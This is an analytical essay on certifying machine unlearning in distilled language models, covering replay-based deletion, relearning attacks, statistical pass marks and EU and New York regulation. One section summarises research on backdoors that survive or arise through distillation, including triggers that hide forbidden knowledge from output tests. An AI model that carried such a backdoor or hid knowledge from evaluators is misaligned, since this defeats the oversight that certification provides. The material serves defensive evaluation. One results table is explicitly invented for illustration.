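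Exact removal is possible for a language model if the developer prepares for it. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) logged a training run, including the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rates. To delete examples, the system returned to a checkpoint from before their first use and replayed the rest of the run with those examples contributing nothing. When a random 5% of examples was deleted from a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, every stored value in the replay exactly matched a separate reference run. Because the weights are identical, distilling both models in the same way would produce identical students.

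This works only for data in the logged run, which here continued the training of an existing model. Developers can't apply the method to a model whose training they didn't record. Bogen and colleagues make a similar point about Llama 3 405B, which nobody can now make compatible with methods like SISA because its training didn't use them. The method also may not save much computation. If a request covers 100 examples scattered at random through a run, the first will appear about 1% of the way through on average, so the developer has to replay about 99% of the run.

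These proofs also certify the procedure that produced a model, not its weights. Bourtoule and colleagues note that models trained on different data can end up with the same weights, so an auditor who has only the student's weights cannot confirm that its teacher's developer deleted a record. The auditor needs documentation of both the unlearning and the distillation.

### Removing data and removing a capability

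All of these guarantees concern particular training examples. Yoon and colleagues argue that researchers should reserve the term "machine unlearning" for deleting such examples. They describe WMDP as a test of whether a method suppresses a dangerous capability, because nobody has specified which training documents the capability came from.

Deleting data may leave a capability untouched. Suppose that 1,000 documents describe how to make a toxin and a developer removes one of them. A model retrained without that document would still know the method, and a student distilled from it might pass a test on the method with probability 0.9. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, the unlearned teacher's student could then pass with a probability of up to 0.94 without violating the guarantee, so a valid certificate offers no protection against the toxin.

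The developer could try to delete all 1,000 documents, but the proofs become much weaker for large deletions. Guo and colleagues' worst-case bound on the error grows with roughly the square of the number of records deleted together, so it is about a million times as large for 1,000 records as for one. SISA would save little retraining, because the documents would probably be spread across every shard. The developer may also miss some relevant documents, or the model may derive the method from ordinary chemistry.

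Conversely, a model can stop reproducing the forgotten examples but keep an ability it gained from them. In a distillation example from Yoon and colleagues, a company trains a model on mathematical reasoning written by another company's model, without permission, and later has to make its model unlearn it. If the model refuses the original problems but remains better at mathematics because of them, the data still influence it. Exact unlearning would require the model to lose that improvement, unless a model retrained without the data would also have it.

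The fresh students in the Korean experiment resist relearning, which is what a developer wants when removing a capability. But the text used to distill them included the Korean documents, so they would not satisfy someone who had asked for one of those documents to be deleted.

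## When a student needs its own certificate

A company can distil many students from one certified teacher, so it matters whether each student needs its own certificate. A certifier could let every student inherit the teacher's certificate, require a new certificate for each student, or let a student inherit the teacher's if it meets certain conditions and passes a shorter test. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have argued for any of these policies specifically for knowledge removal, but each has some support in related research or regulation.

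### The case for inheritance

If the teacher's certificate is based on a mathematical proof, the post-processing argument extends it to the student, provided that the distillation text and starting weights don't depend on the forgotten data. The guarantee doesn't require testing the student, though a test might catch a mistake in carrying out the procedure.

The argument has no proof and rests on experiments. In all six combinations of method and task that Lee and colleagues tried, a fresh student relearned the removed ability more slowly than its teacher. If this is generally true, fresh students of a teacher that resists relearning will resist it at least as well as the teacher does, and testing each student would waste money.

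Lee and colleagues come closest to this position. They advise companies that already plan to distil a model to unlearn first, and they expect this to make the removal robust at little extra cost. But they ran relearning attacks on their own students and do not suggest skipping such tests. Their RMU arithmetic teacher had 6.8% accuracy on the forbidden problems and would have met a pass mark of 10%. Without a separate test, its certificate would have covered a student that quickly relearned those problems.

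### The case for a new certificate each time

Zhao and colleagues already require a new certificate after any change to a model's file, and distillation changes much more than a repair does. A list of conditions for inheritance could also miss a way for knowledge to pass from teacher to student that nobody has discovered yet. A list written before July 2025, for example, would probably have missed subliminal learning.

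A teacher and its student may also need different certificates. Lee and colleagues' unlearned teachers quickly regained Korean under attack, so a certifier could at most have said that people who can only send prompts couldn't get Korean from them. Their fresh students resisted the attacks much better and might have qualified for a certificate that also covers attackers who hold the weights. A student can't inherit this stronger certificate from a teacher that never had it, so the developer has to test the student to get one.

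The main objection to fully certifying each student is the cost. Companies often release a model in several sizes, and each size would need new test questions and new comparison models. Companies would also have less reason to unlearn the teacher first if its students needed as much testing as any other model.

### Conditions for inheriting

Under conditional inheritance, a student's certificate would reuse the teacher's evidence, such as the definition of the removed knowledge and the test questions, and add a relearning test run on the student. The experiments suggest four conditions for inheritance.

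The student should start from random weights, and the developer should be able to prove it. The developer could save the initial weights, or a digital fingerprint of them, so an auditor can check that they differ from the teacher's. Recording only the random seed is not enough, because such records can be wrong, as they were for some Pythia models. Copying any trained component into the student, as Mistral did with its image processor, would break the requirement to start from random weights.

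The certifier should have tested the teacher's probabilities as well as its answers. A teacher that gives a secret town a probability of 5% may never name the town, but its students can still learn it. The test should compare the teacher's probabilities for forbidden answers with those of a model that never had the knowledge, using a random sample of the actual distillation text.

Even a large sample of text can look clean when the full text contains many leaks. If a fraction p of positions leak something, the chance that n randomly chosen positions all look clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A certifier who finds no leak in a million random positions can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about three in a million leak. For a student trained on 12 trillion tokens, like the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, that still allows up to about 36 million leaks.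 Testing the teacher makes a leaky student less likely but can't replace testing the student.

The developer should know the student's training text and loss, since the text can supply knowledge that the teacher's outputs don't contain. For a deletion request, the text must also exclude the deleted records. For a dangerous capability, including relevant text may help, as long as the student learns only the teacher's uninformative probabilities for it.

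Finally, the student should not be trained on the removed subject later, because even a little fine-tuning can teach it the subject again. A certificate should therefore name one saved version of the student and lapse when the developer trains the student further, unless a new relearning test shows no change.

Some of these conditions have stronger support than others. A controlled experiment with two students of the same teacher supports the condition on random starting weights, and relearning attacks show directly what later training can do. The evidence for testing probabilities is more indirect, coming from teachers that had not unlearned anything, worked examples and a few students that relearned easily.

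### Three students of one teacher

Suppose a company trains a model, uses unlearning to remove its knowledge of a toxin, and gets the resulting teacher certified. The certifier checked the teacher's probabilities on a large sample of text and found them close to those of a model that never learned about the toxin. The company then makes three students. The first starts from random weights, the second is a pruned copy of the original model from before the unlearning, and the third is another company's model, fine-tuned on text the teacher generated.

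| Condition | Fresh student | Student pruned from the original | Separately pretrained student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | Yes | No | No |
| Teacher's probabilities tested | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training text known | Yes | Yes, but the original's text covered the toxin | Only for the fine-tuning |
| No later training on the toxin | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What it needs | A shorter test | A full certificate | A full certificate, if one is possible |

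Only the fresh student meets all four conditions, so only it should inherit the teacher's certificate. If the company later fine-tunes it on toxicology papers to sell it to hospitals, the fine-tuned version no longer qualifies.

The pruned student may be the most misleading of the three. It starts with whatever toxin knowledge survived the pruning, and distillation trains it to behave as if it had none. It could pass every output test its teacher passed and still relearn the toxin knowledge quickly, as the copy of the base model did in the oracle-matching experiment. The same could be true of a student made by pruning the unlearned teacher.

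For the separately pretrained student, the teacher's certificate covers only what the fine-tuning text could have added, not what the student learned in pretraining. If the company that pretrained the student had filtered its data and obtained a certificate for that model, the two certificates together would be useful evidence. Otherwise the student needs its own unlearning and a full set of tests, and there may be no comparable model that lacks the knowledge and could serve as a baseline.

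### How to test the student

The tester should run the same relearning attack on the student and on a control, a similar model that never had the knowledge. The best control would differ from the student only in that its teacher never learned the forbidden material. That teacher would still go through the same unlearning, and the control would train on the same text as the student for the same number of steps. The control should also match the student's general ability, since a more capable model may learn anything faster.

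These invented results, from attacks at three learning rates, show how the choice of rate and of stopping point can affect the outcome.

| Learning rate | Student after 40 steps | Control after 40 steps | Student after 500 steps | Control after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 2% | 2% | 9% | 8% |
| 0.0001 | 14% | 5% | 41% | 38% |
| 0.001 | 6% | 4% | 30% | 33% |
| Highest score | 14% | 5% | 41% | 38% |

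A tester who used only the lowest rate would conclude that the student has no head start. The middle rate shows a gap of nine percentage points after 40 steps, which shrinks to three after 500 as the control catches up. Averaging the results from all three rates would reduce the early gap to less than four points. The certificate should therefore report the highest score at each stage, as Lee and colleagues did in their main comparisons. In one set of tests, they gave results after both 40 and 500 steps.

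The tester should also attack the teacher. If the teacher quickly relearns its suppressed knowledge, the attack is strong enough to find such knowledge, so slow relearning by the student is stronger evidence that the student lacks it. If neither model relearns, the attack may be too weak.

Because training is partly random, one control is not enough to set a pass mark. If a student has no hidden knowledge and is compared with n controls trained from different random seeds, all n + 1 models are equally likely to relearn fastest, so the student has a 1/(n + 1) chance of coming first. A rule that fails any student faster than all the controls would therefore wrongly fail about 17% of clean students with five controls and 5% with 19. Yang and Yeung encountered pass marks that rejected their own reference model, which shows why certifiers should calculate this error rate beforehand. A lenient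 rule may pass a student that has hidden knowledge, because a small head start can fall within the controls' normal range.

The attacks take little compute compared with distillation. In the Korean experiment, each attack used about eight million tokens, so running it at ten learning rates took about 80 million, or 4% of the two billion tokens used for distillation. For a student distilled on 12 trillion tokens, even 1,000 attacks of that size would use less than 0.1% as many tokens. Larger models may need longer and more varied attacks, but saving compute is a poor reason to skip them.

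The controls cost far more because each is a complete model. Training even one at full size would at least double the cost of distillation, and its teacher would also have to be trained from scratch without the forbidden material. A company that could afford to train such a teacher would have little need for unlearning.

One way around this is to test the whole procedure on small models first. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Distilling 19 controls of the same size as Lee and colleagues' Korean models would therefore take less than 0.003% of the arithmetic needed for a 12-billion-parameter student trained on 12 trillion tokens. Even if the procedure works on small models, a large student might behave differently.

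Another way is to use the full-sized student as its own control. The company would invent 400 facts and randomly split them into two lists. It would train the original model on the first list, then remove that list along with the toxin knowledge, and keep the second list out of all training. After distillation, the tester would fine-tune one copy of the student on each list. If the student learned the first list faster, some information about those facts had survived. This method doesn't require another large model, but the company must plan it before unlearning, and a few hundred invented facts may be easier to remove than knowledge spread through thousands of documents. Nobody appears to have used this method to certify a student.

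A shorter test for a fresh student could reuse the teacher's questions and the small controls made for the same procedure. It should still include the relearning attack, the part that would have caught the arithmetic student.

### Poisoned data and backdoors

The conditions for inheritance assume that nobody has tampered with the distillation data. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma, Mitra and colleagues (2025) experimented with image classifiers and found that tampered data gave students a backdoor that their teachers did not have. The students still did well on ordinary images, so a normal accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor. The attack is designed to work on a student with random starting weights, so meeting the first condition would not prevent it.

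A teacher with a backdoor poses a different risk, and the evidence on whether students inherit the backdoor is mixed. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) distilled six language models that contained backdoors from earlier research. The backdoors worked in 10% to 93% of tests on the teachers but in less than 6% on the students. The researchers then built backdoors intended to survive distillation, and some of these worked in up to about 60% of tests on students. The students were pretrained models, so the figures may not apply to students trained from scratch. The older backdoors' failure to transfer is weak evidence of safety, because their designers had not tried to make them transfer.

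A certificate that a model lacks certain knowledge would not normally cover backdoors, but the two problems could overlap if a student revealed forbidden knowledge only when a prompt contained a secret trigger. Such a student could pass every test of its answers while the knowledge remained in its weights, where a relearning attack might detect it. A certifier should also ask where the distillation data came from and who could have changed it, since a list of dataset names would not reveal tampering.

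### How current rules treat distilled models

Current rules that cover distilled models mostly concern dangerous capabilities and company reporting. They don't require anyone to remove knowledge from a model or certify that it is gone, but they show how regulators have approached similar questions about related models.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published on 10 July 2025, comes closest to conditional inheritance. It gives developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter lets a company compare a new model with a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have completed a full risk assessment with an acceptable result or have been on the market before the chapter was published. The company must also know enough about the reference model and have no other reason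 to think its risks are unacceptable.

The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it meets three criteria:

- The company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
- No known difference between the models, for example in design or safeguards, is likely to increase the risk materially.

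The company must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty, such as missing information about the reference model.

These criteria compare two finished models, regardless of whether one was distilled from the other. An earlier draft was more explicit about whether one model derives from another. In comments on the third draft, from March 2025, Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* praised a measure that avoided duplicating work for "derived models".

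A model that qualifies for a particular risk still needs a safety report, but the company can skip independent outside evaluation of that risk and need not give outside researchers free access to study it after release. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, shows that the company must still explain in its report how both models meet the criteria. If the new model qualifies for every identified risk, the company can also skip the updates otherwise due every six months for its most capable models. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* also lists an exemption from publishing summaries.

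Two of the Code's rules would suit a knowledge-removal scheme. Under the first, if the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped for the new model. A certifier could likewise review every student when someone recovers the removed knowledge from its teacher, although a six-month deadline would help little if anyone can already download the weights. Under the second, which resembles the condition on later training, a company that deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its safety case must finish a new assessment before releasing the change.

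The benchmark criterion alone would be a poor test of removal, because a student that merely suppresses its knowledge would score as low as one that lacks it. However, the Code also calls for evaluators to match the skills of likely misusers and lists fine-tuning as one way to bring out a model's abilities, so it would allow a relearning attack.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally took a different approach, treating some distilled models as frontier models in their own right, but the state later dropped this rule. The legislature defined knowledge distillation broadly enough to include training a smaller model on a larger one's output. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a model distilled from a frontier model would have counted if its computing cost exceeded $5 million, compared with $100 million for other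 models. This is the nearest legal parallel to assessing every student separately, because being distilled from a frontier model lowered the threshold for regulating the student.

The governor signed that version on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment removed the clause on distillation. The amended law defines a frontier model as a broadly trained model that used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that California's law uses the same threshold.

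Many students will fall well below New York's threshold. By the same rule of thumb, training a 12-billion-parameter student on 12 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²³ operations, not counting those used to run its teacher. That is less than a hundredth of that threshold and about a twelfth of the 10²⁵ operations above which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

The amended text may still treat students differently according to their starting weights. Under the New York State Legislature's wording, a model's computing total includes the original training run and any material modifications the developer makes to an earlier model. On a plain reading, a pruned copy of a frontier model could carry its parent's total, while a newly initialized student would start from zero. This is only one possible interpretation, since the law doesn't mention pruning. A developer must also publish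 a new transparency report before or when it releases a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model.

The US Federal Trade Commission's deletion orders, such as the one in the Everalbum settlement, punish misuse of data and do not certify what a model has forgotten. Whether such an order applies to a student trained only on a deleted model's outputs would depend on how the order defines the models to be deleted. A broad definition could require a company to delete a student even if tests showed that none of the data had influenced it.

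Developers' safety frameworks usually start from what a model can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, reports that companies commit to testing whether their models are approaching dangerous capability thresholds. Such a test could apply to a student regardless of its teacher's results. METR has also published a template framework with a section called "Safely derived models", so the idea of relying on an earlier model's assessment appears in company policy as well as in the EU's Code.
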